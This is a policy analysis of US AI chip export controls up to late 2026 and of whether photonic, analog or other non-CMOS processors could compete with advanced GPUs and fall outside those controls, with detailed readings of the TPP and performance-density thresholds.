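# Hedging AI chip controls against an unlikely shift away from CMOS hardware

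## How AI chips are controlled through the factories that make them

Export controls on AI chips limit who may buy, make or use the processors that run advanced AI systems. The United States has introduced many of them since October 2022, mainly to hold back China, and the Netherlands restricts sales of the machines that print the chips. These controls have force because few companies design the processors, fewer can manufacture them, and only one sells the machine that the most advanced factories depend on. A government with authority over those companies can influence who develops and runs AI on a large scale.

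That hold would weaken if competitive AI hardware were made in other factories with other machines. Processors that compute with light, or several other designs, might in principle make this possible. The chance looks small, but a government whose AI policy depends heavily on a handful of factories still has to decide how much to spend guarding against it, and when.

### From transistor to data centre

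An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers together. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), such as Nvidia's H100 and H200. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and AI researchers took them up around 2010–2012. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) says that training and deploying an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of accelerators, wired together in large data centres.

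Almost all AI chips use silicon CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits. These circuits arrange transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, in pairs of opposite type, so that one is off while the other is on. Very little current flows except when the transistors switch, which lets designers fit tens of billions of them on one chip.

Manufacturers label each generation of their process with a node name in nanometres (nm). The number once gave the size of the chip's smallest feature. It no longer matches any physical dimension, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process. Sastry and colleagues count 7 nm and below as high-end. Mature nodes, usually 28 nm or larger, produce chips for cars and household electronics and don't need leading-edge equipment.

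Most companies that design AI chips don't own a factory. Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes other firms' chips in its own fabrication plants, or fabs. Other contractors may then package and test the chips. Packaging also adds high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.

The hardest step in the fab is lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, shine 193 nm light through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. A fab without EUV can still reach fairly advanced nodes by printing a single layer in several passes, but each pass adds time, expense and a chance of error.

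SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, uses DUV machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders put the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at only about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC therefore gets half as many chips to sell from a wafer that costs at least as much to process. David Dai of the broker Bernstein, quoted in the article, thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their transistors further with the tools they have.

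### Why governments go after hardware

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make computing power, or "compute", easier to govern than the other things an AI developer needs: data, algorithms and skilled people.

AI data centres are detectable because they are so large. A large one can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and draw more than 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that there were only about 140 data centres of that power class in the world in 2023. Such a building needs permits and a power supply, and it shows up on satellite images. Sastry and colleagues concede that detectability has limits. A government could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an outsider who finds the building still does not know what is running in it.

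AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, for example by unplugging the network cable. Two users also cannot use the same hour of a chip's computing time. By contrast, once somebody publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

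Compute is also quantifiable, unlike the talent of a research team. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a measurable speed, memory and connection bandwidth, so regulators can set legal thresholds.

Supply-chain concentration strengthens the other three. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market at 10 nm and below in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. These shares date from 2020 to 2023 and will have changed since, but the high barriers to entry that produced them prevent new suppliers from appearing quickly.

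The four properties are not equally permanent. Any large computer takes up space, uses power and has an owner who can deny others access, whatever its processors are, but the concentration of the supply chain is specific to today's chip industry. Sastry and colleagues note that the supply chain could change in ways that make compute harder to govern. They also list hardware progress among the limits of compute governance and advise governments to review periodically which computing technologies they control.

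### The American regime in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers the American rules. It keeps a list of controlled items, and an exporter needs a licence to send a listed item to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. Where the Bureau applies a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that a foreign factory makes with American technology can fall under US control even if it never enters the United States, so the US government can restrict a foundry in Taiwan.

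The Bureau has expanded this system "in fits and starts" since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. As of December 2026, the rules form four layers.

The October 2022 US controls covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and the manufacture of advanced semiconductors in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them from 17 November 2023. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

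In January 2026 the Bureau loosened this layer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and lesser chips to users in China and Macau, provided that a chip stays below a TPP of 21,000 and a set memory bandwidth. The conditions are elaborate:

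- The exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer for the same product, and that the order will not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.
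- The buyer must screen the people who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list any who belong to China or certain other countries.

The easing applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chip for a data centre in a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

The effect of the change depends on numbers that nobody yet knows. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, report an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese fabs were likely to produce in the year. Before the change, the best chip Nvidia could legally sell there was the H20, which they describe as about six times less powerful. But the estimate covers what Washington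 would permit, and Beijing has reportedly made some of its own approvals conditional on purchases of domestic chips. Tang and Tran also doubt that American officials can check how the chips are used once they are in China.

Controls on finished chips would achieve little if China could buy the chipmaking tools to produce its own. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to the best DUV machines. ASML has shipped no EUV machine to China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

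In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* revised the export rules for chipmaking equipment. It also added export controls on high-bandwidth memory and changed the definition of an advanced-node chip, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains. The rule created an exception that permits limited exports to less advanced fabs. Older fabs can therefore still buy a good deal of equipment, although the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would end most of the remaining DUV lithography sales.

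A barred company could try to have a foreign foundry make its chips, ordering either under its own name or through a front company. To block orders made under a company's own name, the Bureau lists companies individually. It put two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, on its Entity List of restricted parties. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that a foundry now needs a licence to send chips to them.

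Front companies are harder to catch, so in January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) began requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which involve approved designers, designers that meet the Bureau's criteria for "authorized" status, and approved packaging companies. It also gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval.

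The Bureau narrowed these routes in November 2026. Designers can no longer count as authorized unless they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of favoured countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this excludes Israeli firms unless they already hold approval.

**Remote access.** A company does not have to own a chip to use it. Chinese firms that could not buy the most advanced processors could, it seemed, legally rent time on them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this practice. (American officials now write "super intelligence" where most people write "AI", hence the title of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing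 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release that announced it.)

The rule requires a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the combined computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips that advanced models require. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites, because the rule counts their combined capacity. An exporter must also find out whom the data centre serves. If the operator will not disclose this, the law presumes that the exporter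 knew of the forbidden use.

Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American companies. The same applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties. The data-centre control does not cover systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that online shops and social media run. In the same rule, the Bureau formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that was never enforced.

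This newest layer is also the least settled. The Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. It used to advise that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and it had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the rule as a broader claim of authority than the Bureau had made before. The Bureau, however, maintains that much of this remote use has been unlawful since 2023.

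### The assumption under all four layers

Every product in this account is a digital chip from an advanced silicon fab. Engineers are also working on other ways to do the arithmetic of AI:

- Photonic processors do part of their arithmetic with light and normally work alongside electronic chips.
- Analog in-memory processors store numbers as electrical properties of memory cells and multiply them on the spot, which saves moving data back and forth.
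- Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons and pass brief pulses between them.
- Superconducting processors run at a few degrees above absolute zero, where current flows without resistance.
- Thermodynamic processors use the random noise in physical circuits to draw the random samples that some AI methods need.

Some of these designs can be made in ordinary CMOS fabs, and a few in quite old ones. They matter here because withholding chips, or computing time on them, hurts a buyer only as long as nobody outside the controlled supply chain can offer something as good. Withholding an EUV machine hurts only a chipmaker that needs very small transistors to compete, and monitoring advanced foundries achieves little if the important orders go elsewhere. All four layers therefore rest on the assumption that competitive AI computing needs leading-edge CMOS. Past challengers to CMOS, including gallium arsenide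 and early superconducting logic, have mostly failed to displace it, which supports that assumption.

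## What kind of hardware shift would escape the controls

To escape these controls, a new kind of processor would have to meet two conditions. First, complete systems built from it would have to compete with advanced CMOS systems at training large AI models or running them for many users (inference). Second, a company would have to be able to make those systems without the controlled factories, equipment and components. A hardware shift is a change that meets both conditions.

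The performance condition concerns complete systems because a chip can be extremely fast at one operation and still be uncompetitive once its builders add memory, network links, a host computer and software. The relevant measures are the time, energy and money it takes to train a model, or to answer a question at a given quality. A new processor could be half as fast as an H200 and still meet the condition if its total cost were a third as much. It would not need to handle training either. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) puts inference at 90% of the energy used in commercial AI deployments, so a country that moved inference to uncontrolled hardware could keep its scarce GPUs for training.

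The supply condition also applies to the whole machine. A photonic chip from an old fab is of little use to a sanctioned buyer if it works only with a 3 nm control chip or needs the high-bandwidth memory that US rules restrict.

| | Needs the controlled supply chain | Can be made outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **Competes on large-scale AI** | Nvidia's H200. The controls work as intended. | A hardware shift. No alternative processor has independently shown that it belongs here. |
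| **Does not compete** | The photonic processor of Lightmatter, a Californian company, with its 12 nm electronics. It has no effect on the controls. | ACCEL, a vision chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing. An old fab can make it, but it cannot run a language model. |

A competitive photonic processor that depended on TSMC for its electronics would belong beside the H200 in this table. It might worry Nvidia, but governments could restrict it through TSMC.

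Photonics attracts attention because it looks able to meet the supply condition. MERICS's *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*, a comment from a German think tank on China, notes that photonic chips use larger nodes and older machinery, which China has in abundance. *Controlling Light*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recounts a 2020 argument by Yichen Shen, who runs the photonics company Lightelligence, that photonics would let a system's 28 nm electronic chips do the work of 7 nm ones. It is harder to tell whether photonics can meet the performance condition, which depends partly on how a photonic chip does arithmetic.

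### Multiplying with light

A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, arranged in tables, or matrices. To process an input, the computer multiplies a matrix by a list of input numbers. Each number in the result is a weighted sum:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Microsoft's analog optical computer, which Kalinin and colleagues describe, does this sum with light. It has sixteen tiny LEDs, and the brightness of each represents an input, x. Lenses spread each LED's light along one row of a liquid-crystal panel, where the fraction of light that each patch reflects represents a weight, w. A detector for each column adds up the products by collecting the light from that column's patches. If two LEDs have brightnesses of 0.5 and 0.8, and their patches in one column reflect 0.2 and 0.5 of the light, the detector receives 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

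All 256 multiplications happen in a single pass of light, and the weights can stay in the panel instead of being fetched from memory. Because brightness cannot be negative, a second panel handles the negative weights, and the electronics subtract one result from the other.

Most photonic processors shrink these optics onto a chip. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares the main designs. In one, light splits and recombines so that its waves reinforce or cancel each other. This design is flexible, but its components take up a lot of room. Tiny ring-shaped channels are more compact and can process several colours at once, but small changes in temperature disturb them. Patterned layers that bend light use very little energy but are hard to reprogram.

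### Where the savings go

The multiplication itself can be very cheap. Four other parts of the job reduce the gain for the system as a whole.

One obstacle for optical chips is conversion between digital and analog signals. A chip with an N × N array of weights needs up to N² conversions to set the weights, then N to enter each input and N to read each output. If it processes B inputs with the same weights, it performs N²B multiplications for N² + 2NB conversions. With N = 128 and a single input, that is about one multiplication per conversion, so using light saves almost no energy. With a thousand inputs, it is about 60 multiplications per conversion. This count fits an analysis described in the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The analysis found that optical hardware saves energy on language models mainly when both the model and the batch of inputs are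 large.

Precision is also hard to achieve in analog hardware, because noise blurs the signal and each additional bit requires the machine to distinguish levels half as far apart. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), the energy needed for photonic computing rises at least exponentially with precision. Lightmatter's engineers partly avoid this by giving each block of numbers a shared scale factor, which narrows the range the analog part must cover. They amplify the result before conversion to preserve small differences, though this can cut off the largest values. They also had to stabilise each of the processor's roughly one million photonic elements.

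Memory limits the gain even if the arithmetic takes no time or energy. According to Lightmatter, fetching and moving data takes at least as much of the time and energy of AI workloads as the computation does. If computation accounts for half of the energy, eliminating that half would only double a system's efficiency. CSIS notes that matrix multiplication makes up more than 90% of the operations in neural-network inference, but that figure counts operations and doesn't measure energy use.

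The size of photonic components makes the memory problem worse. Lightmatter's processor has four cores that hold 128 × 128 weights each, or 65,536 in total. Each core measures 14 by 25 mm, according to Physics World. A model with 3 billion weights would have to pass through the cores in about 46,000 loads, all from ordinary electronic memory.

Finally, a neural network applies a nonlinear function between its layers. Without one, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Light beams normally pass through each other without interacting, so most designs switch back to electronics for this step. Liu and colleagues, all of whom work for Lightelligence, expect electronic processors to keep handling nonlinear and control-heavy tasks. Some researchers are trying to avoid that switch, and Penn Engineering reports a photonic chip that performs nonlinear functions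 with light.

### What the machines have done

ACCEL meets the supply condition more clearly than any other processor here. SMIC made its electronic half in a standard 180 nm process, which is decades old (Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues, 2023, *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks*). Etched glass plates bend the light from an image so that its main features fall on a grid of 1,024 light sensors. The electronics then add or subtract the sensors' currents according to stored weights of +1 or −1. The chip outputs the answer as voltages, so it needs no analog-to-digital converters.

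Chen and colleagues tested ACCEL on pictures of sorrel horses, ambulances and wardrobes. It classified 82.0% of them correctly, taking 72 nanoseconds and using 4.38 nanojoules per picture. An Nvidia A100 running a digital network with the same accuracy took 0.26 milliseconds and used 18.5 millijoules. ACCEL was therefore about 3,600 times faster and used about 4 million times less energy, and these ratios made headlines.

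But the GPU received the pictures one at a time, which leaves most of a chip designed for large batches idle. Chen and colleagues also calculated ACCEL's speed in two ways. They got about 4,550 trillion operations per second (TOPS) by counting the operations that the light performs in the plates, and 301 TOPS by counting only those that LeNet, a small digital network, would need for the same accuracy. ACCEL's layers are also tiny compared with those of language models, and its etched plates cannot be rewritten. TechRadar similarly notes that the headline figures cover a fixed set of analog operations and don't measure performance on general-purpose code.

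Lightelligence's PACE is easier to reprogram. It combines a photonic chip of more than 16,000 components with a 28 nm control chip, and it multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix in 3 nanoseconds. Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, tested it on Ising problems, which require setting many variables to +1 or −1 to minimise a total "energy". Liu and colleagues report that PACE solved these problems about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs.

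These problems suit the machine unusually well because the solver repeats a small multiplication many times, each step has to wait for the last, and a little noise helps it search. *Optical Ising machine* (Li and Ren, 2026) describes Ising machines as purpose-built for such optimisation problems. So the result is good evidence of low latency, the delay before an answer arrives, but we can infer little from it about large AI models. PACE also dates from 2021. Its successor, the Tianshu card of 2025, has a 128 × 128 matrix and runs commercial models, but Lightelligence's *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2026) claims an advantage over GPUs only in latency and only for specific algorithms.

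Lightmatter's processor comes closest to a general-purpose AI chip. It runs unmodified versions of ResNet, an image-recognition network, and BERT, an early language model, and it also plays Atari games. It performs 65.5 TOPS in a 16-bit format on 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.8 TOPS per watt. Kalinin and colleagues give up to 4.5 TOPS per watt for the latest GPUs, though at 8 bits. But according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher who took no part in the work, calculated that the processor is three times faster and ten times more energy-efficient than an A100. The ranking depends on the GPU chosen and the number format used to rate it.

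Accuracy is a bigger worry. Liu and colleagues report that ResNet kept 97.8% of its 32-bit digital accuracy on a standard set of small images. The heise online article reports that the processor reaches 90% of a conventional chip's accuracy in image classification, but just under 30% in answering natural-language questions. The language gap is serious because language accounts for most of the demand for AI computing.

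The processor also does badly on the supply condition. Its package contains 50 billion transistors, and its control logic is made at 12 nm. CSIS says the US equipment controls target logic below 14–16 nm. A Chinese manufacturer would have to redesign the electronics for an older process or use some of the country's scarce advanced capacity, which could otherwise be used to make GPUs.

Microsoft's computer avoids that dependence by using LEDs, a liquid-crystal panel, light detectors and commercially available amplifiers. Its electronics apply the nonlinear function without converting the signal to digital. Kalinin and colleagues project about 500 TOPS per watt, more than 100 times the figure for GPUs.

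The projected 500 TOPS per watt is for a planned system with 100 million weights in 25 modules. The existing machine has 256 weights, or 4,096 when it works through a larger model in pieces. It classified handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, using networks that were trained on a digital computer and had most of their weights in layers that also ran digitally. Practical models would need up to 2 billion weights and 1,000 modules, by the same paper's estimate. Lightelligence quotes an anonymous reviewer of the PACE paper who complained that optimistic extrapolation from small demonstrations is common in photonic computing, and who praised PACE because its figures came from the complete system.

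**In-memory chips.** Size is less of a problem for analog chips that compute in memory, because memory cells are much smaller than photonic components. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* cites IBM's 64-core chip as a leading electronic example. The chip can run deep neural networks, but IBM made it in a 14 nm process, so it is not clear that an old fab could make it. Running a network is also far short of competing with a GPU cluster.

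NorthPole, another IBM chip, is a more telling comparison. It is digital but keeps its memory next to its arithmetic units. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) describes a test in which 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion weights, with lower latency and much better energy efficiency than GPUs including the A100 and H100. Part of the reason is that the model fitted in the cards' on-chip memory. It takes up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and the cards have about 3 gigabytes between them. The GPUs also did some of their work at 16 bits where NorthPole used 4. The test shows that an unusual design can beat GPUs at inference on a small language model, but a model a hundred times larger would need a hundred times as many cards.

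None of the photonic results published in 2026 closes the gap, although some address weaknesses of the earlier machines. In *Integrated photonic neural network with on-chip backpropagation training*, Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2026) trained a photonic network on the chip itself, whereas Microsoft's machine leaves training to a digital computer. The strongest result with published efficiency figures comes from a pair of photonic chips described by Optica, a scientific society. The chips performed both linear and nonlinear operations and achieved 1.39 TOPS per watt on the linear ones, roughly the level of a GPU. They balanced a pole on a moving cart perfectly and controlled a pendulum well, but both tasks are beginners' exercises in machine learning.

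Companies claim much more. Lumai, a photonics start-up, says it can run Llama language models with 8 and 70 billion weights on 90% less power, but Live in the Future, which reports the claim, notes that the figures are unaudited. Independent confirmation would be stronger evidence than all the image and game results above, because data centres do this kind of work. Zhang Tong of the South China Morning Post reports that LightGen, a Chinese optical chip that generates images and video, has a more than hundredfold advantage over Nvidia hardware, but again on selected tasks.

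Researchers in the field are cautious too. Zou Weiwen, who directs a photonic computing laboratory that opened in Shanghai in June 2026, thinks fundamental scientific problems still keep photonic chips from reaching their theoretical performance, Jiang reports in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*.

### Other ways the controls can weaken

SMIC's multi-pass DUV printing weakens chip controls without any hardware shift. SMIC is still making digital CMOS chips, and it still depends on restricted machines and on the companies that supply and repair them. Governments can respond by tightening the rules on those companies, as the MATCH Act would. That response would not work against a processor that could be made without any of those machines.

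More efficient algorithms, by contrast, leave the American lead in hardware as large as before. Suppose a new training method halves the computing a model needs. A Chinese laboratory with 100,000 chips could then do what used to take 200,000, and an American one with a million chips could do what used to take 2 million. But the Chinese laboratory would reach any given level of capability sooner, which matters if the controls are meant to keep it below that level.

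Changes in algorithms could also help bring about a hardware shift. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to formats as short as 4 bits, which Lightmatter sees as an opportunity for photonics because analog computing is cheapest at low precision. Microsoft's machine is suited to models that repeat the same calculation until the answer stops changing, which are expensive to run on digital chips. If such models became popular for other reasons, the machine's prospects would improve even if its optics stayed the same.

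Optical links between electronic chips are the hardest case to classify. An optical interconnect carries data as light but does no arithmetic, unlike a photonic processor, though news reports tend to call both "optical chips". Lightmatter's Passage, now the company's main focus, and Lightelligence's Hummingbird are both interconnects. Hummingbird links electronic chips that TSMC makes at 28 nm, a process well within China's abilities. According to CSIS, Lightelligence claims better latency and efficiency than its competitors on certain AI tasks but has not published the measurements.

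CSIS argues that where moving data is the bottleneck, older chips with optical links could outperform newer chips without them. If the newer system spends time C on arithmetic and time D waiting for data, and the older chips are r times slower at arithmetic but never have to wait, the older system is faster only if rC is less than C + D. If the older chips are ten times slower, for example, the newer system must spend more than 90% of its time waiting for data before the older system is faster.

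The builder of the older system can add chips, and good links make it easier to use many of them together. Ten times as many chips would restore the speed, but they would need more electricity, space and packaging. Owners of advanced chips can also buy optical links, though, which would put the older system behind again.

Zhang (2026), in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*, reports on a recent attempt at Peking University, where researchers joined standard electronic chips with an all-optical interconnect. The 100-fold gain in the headline applies to specific algorithms. The performance condition depends on a comparison with a modern GPU cluster training or running a large model.

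The two conditions can still be applied to optical links. Links that make advanced chips faster are an improvement within the controlled supply chain. Links between 28 nm chips would amount to a hardware shift if the complete system competed on large models and its makers could get every part, including the memory and optical components, from uncontrolled suppliers. Such a shift would be easier to monitor than a photonic one, because its processors would still be digital chips that inspectors can count and rate. But a competitive system would need thousands of them, and each one would look like an ordinary chip from an old factory.

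## Which current rules would still cover a non-CMOS processor

The American rules on chips and data centres are mostly based on how much computing a product can do, so they could apply to a processor that computes with light. The manufacturing rules mostly describe how a factory makes silicon transistors, so a photonic or analog processor from an old fab could escape them. The chip rules also have gaps, and the data-centre rule has the same ones.

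A processor that fits a rule's description may still be outside American jurisdiction if a Chinese company made it without American technology.

Most of the descriptions depend on entry 3A090 in the US control list, which defines the restricted AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the entry in October 2023 and added the foundry presumption in January 2025. The thresholds and definitions below follow the wording of those two rules. BIS corrected the entry in February 2025 and has amended it again since, so an exporter would need the version in force.

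### How the chip entry measures speed

The entry rates a chip by its total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × R × b

R is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length, b, is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. According to National Law Review, the rating comes from the manufacturer's own performance claims.

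An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or twice as many at 8 bits. Multiplying operations per second by bit length gives the same result either way, which makes TPP a reasonable way to compare digital chips.

The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by a counted chip area in square millimetres. The Bureau adopted this measure in 2023 in place of a test of interconnect speed, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) recounts. It catches small chips that a buyer could wire together in large numbers. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

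| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Below 4,800 TPP, the entry exempts chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

The first row suits unusual hardware best because it doesn't mention transistors or factories. However, it covers integrated circuits with one or more "digital processing units", and the word "digital" is awkward. The Bureau's notes give neural and in-memory processors as examples, so it evidently did not mean to exempt every unfamiliar design. But a manufacturer could argue that its digital circuits only control the chip, while light or analog current does the multiplying. That argument looks weak for Lightmatter's processor, which receives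 and returns digital numbers, but much stronger for ACCEL, the Tsinghua vision chip, which takes in light and puts out voltages.

The Bureau could describe optical chips explicitly. A 2001 edition of the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* already included "optical integrated circuits" among the types of integrated circuit, but a chip of a listed type was restricted only if it also met a further condition, such as resistance to radiation.

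The performance density calculation includes only the area of logic dies made in a process with non-planar transistors. A die is a single piece of a processed wafer, and a package may contain several. In a non-planar transistor, such as a FinFET, current flows through a raised channel with the gate wrapped around it, rather than through a flat channel. Manufacturers generally use non-planar transistors at about 16 nm and below. A photonic die has none, so its area does not count.

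The effect of leaving out the photonic die's area depends on the electronics. If they use FinFETs, the smaller area raises the calculated density, so the processor is more likely to be controlled. If the electronics are planar as well, the counted area is zero and the formula divides by zero. The natural reading is that the density tests then do not apply, which leaves only the 4,800 threshold.

A photonic processor with 28 nm electronics could therefore have a TPP of 4,799 and stay off the list. Between three and four of them would match an H100's rating. A buyer who cares about the cost of the whole system may accept using four processors instead of one.

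Optical interconnects fall outside the TPP tests because they perform no multiplications. The interconnect test that the Bureau dropped in 2023 might not have covered them either, because it applied to processors. An advanced GPU with optical links is still controlled because of the GPU itself.

### What "bit length" means for an analog device

A digital multiplier has a definite bit length because it is built to accept numbers of a certain size. An analog processor may represent a number as the brightness of a light beam or the conductance of a memory cell, and noise limits how finely it can distinguish between levels.

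An inspector could assign an analog processor a bit length in at least three ways: by the number format that the software sees, by the resolution of the converters that turn digital numbers into signals, or by the precision that remains after noise. These can differ considerably. Lightmatter's processor presents a 16-bit format to its software, but blocks of numbers share a scale factor so that the analog part has a narrower range to handle. If an inspector counted the analog part as only 8-bit, the TPP would be half as large.

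ACCEL shows how wide the range can be. Its developers gave two speeds for it, 4,550 and 301 trillion operations per second, which count different operations. Its electronic weights are +1 or −1, which one could call 1 bit. The incoming light has no bit length, but suppose an inspector treats it as an 8-bit signal:

| | At 1 bit | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| **Counting a comparable digital network** | 301 TPP | 2,408 TPP |
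| **Counting the plates' operations** | 4,550 TPP | 36,400 TPP |

The highest figure, for a chip that cannot run a language model, is more than twice the H100's, and the lowest is far below any threshold.

The rule's text refers to the inputs of the multiplication, which suggests measuring precision at the converters, but this does not work for a machine that has no converters on its inputs. Photonics companies also like to advertise large numbers, which would bring their products under control, but a company that wanted to export freely could publish a modest precision instead.

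TPP can also overstate how useful an analog chip is, because it measures peak arithmetic rate, and in photonic systems the arithmetic is often less demanding than the rest of the work. The January 2026 easing for China also includes a memory limit, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives as a total bandwidth to ordinary working memory (DRAM) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. But a chip that keeps its weights in its own analog cells needs little DRAM bandwidth, so this limit would hardly constrain it.

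### A photonic processor and the data-centre limit

Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If that figure counts multiplications and additions separately, the TPP is 65.5 × 16 = 1,048. A data centre would then need 11,451 of these processors to exceed the November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP, compared with 758 H100s according to National Law Review. Based on Lightmatter's power figures, the photonic processors would draw about 0.9 megawatts, excluding memory, cooling and other equipment.

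The processor's TPP depends on how its operations were counted. It holds 65,536 weights, so a rate of 65.5 trillion operations per second could mean one multiply-accumulate step per weight every nanosecond, counted as one operation, or one step every two nanoseconds, counted as two. In the first case, the TPP is 2,096, and 5,726 processors would be enough.

But an exporter could send 11,451 or 100,000 of Lightmatter's processors to a data centre without needing a licence under this rule, because it covers only certain listed products. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists them as chips under 3A090 other than high-bandwidth memory, the related computers under 4A090, and associated products, software and technology. Lightmatter's processor has a TPP of 1,048, below 3A090's lowest threshold of 1,600, so it is not a listed chip.

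Non-CMOS processors might still count towards the aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of a mixed data centre. National Law Review describes aggregate TPP as the sum across all the chips in a group. An operator that already served Chinese customers from photonic processors might then need a licence for its next shipment of H200s, though it could keep receiving photonic processors.

If its maker sells it for data centres, the processor, with a TPP of 2,096, would fall under 3A090.a if its 12 nm electronics covered up to about 354 square millimetres, because its performance density would then be at least 5.92. It would fall under 3A090.b if they covered between 354 and 655 square millimetres. Its four photonic cores cover about 1,400 square millimetres. If the rule counted that area too, the density would be at most 1.5 and neither paragraph would cover the processor.

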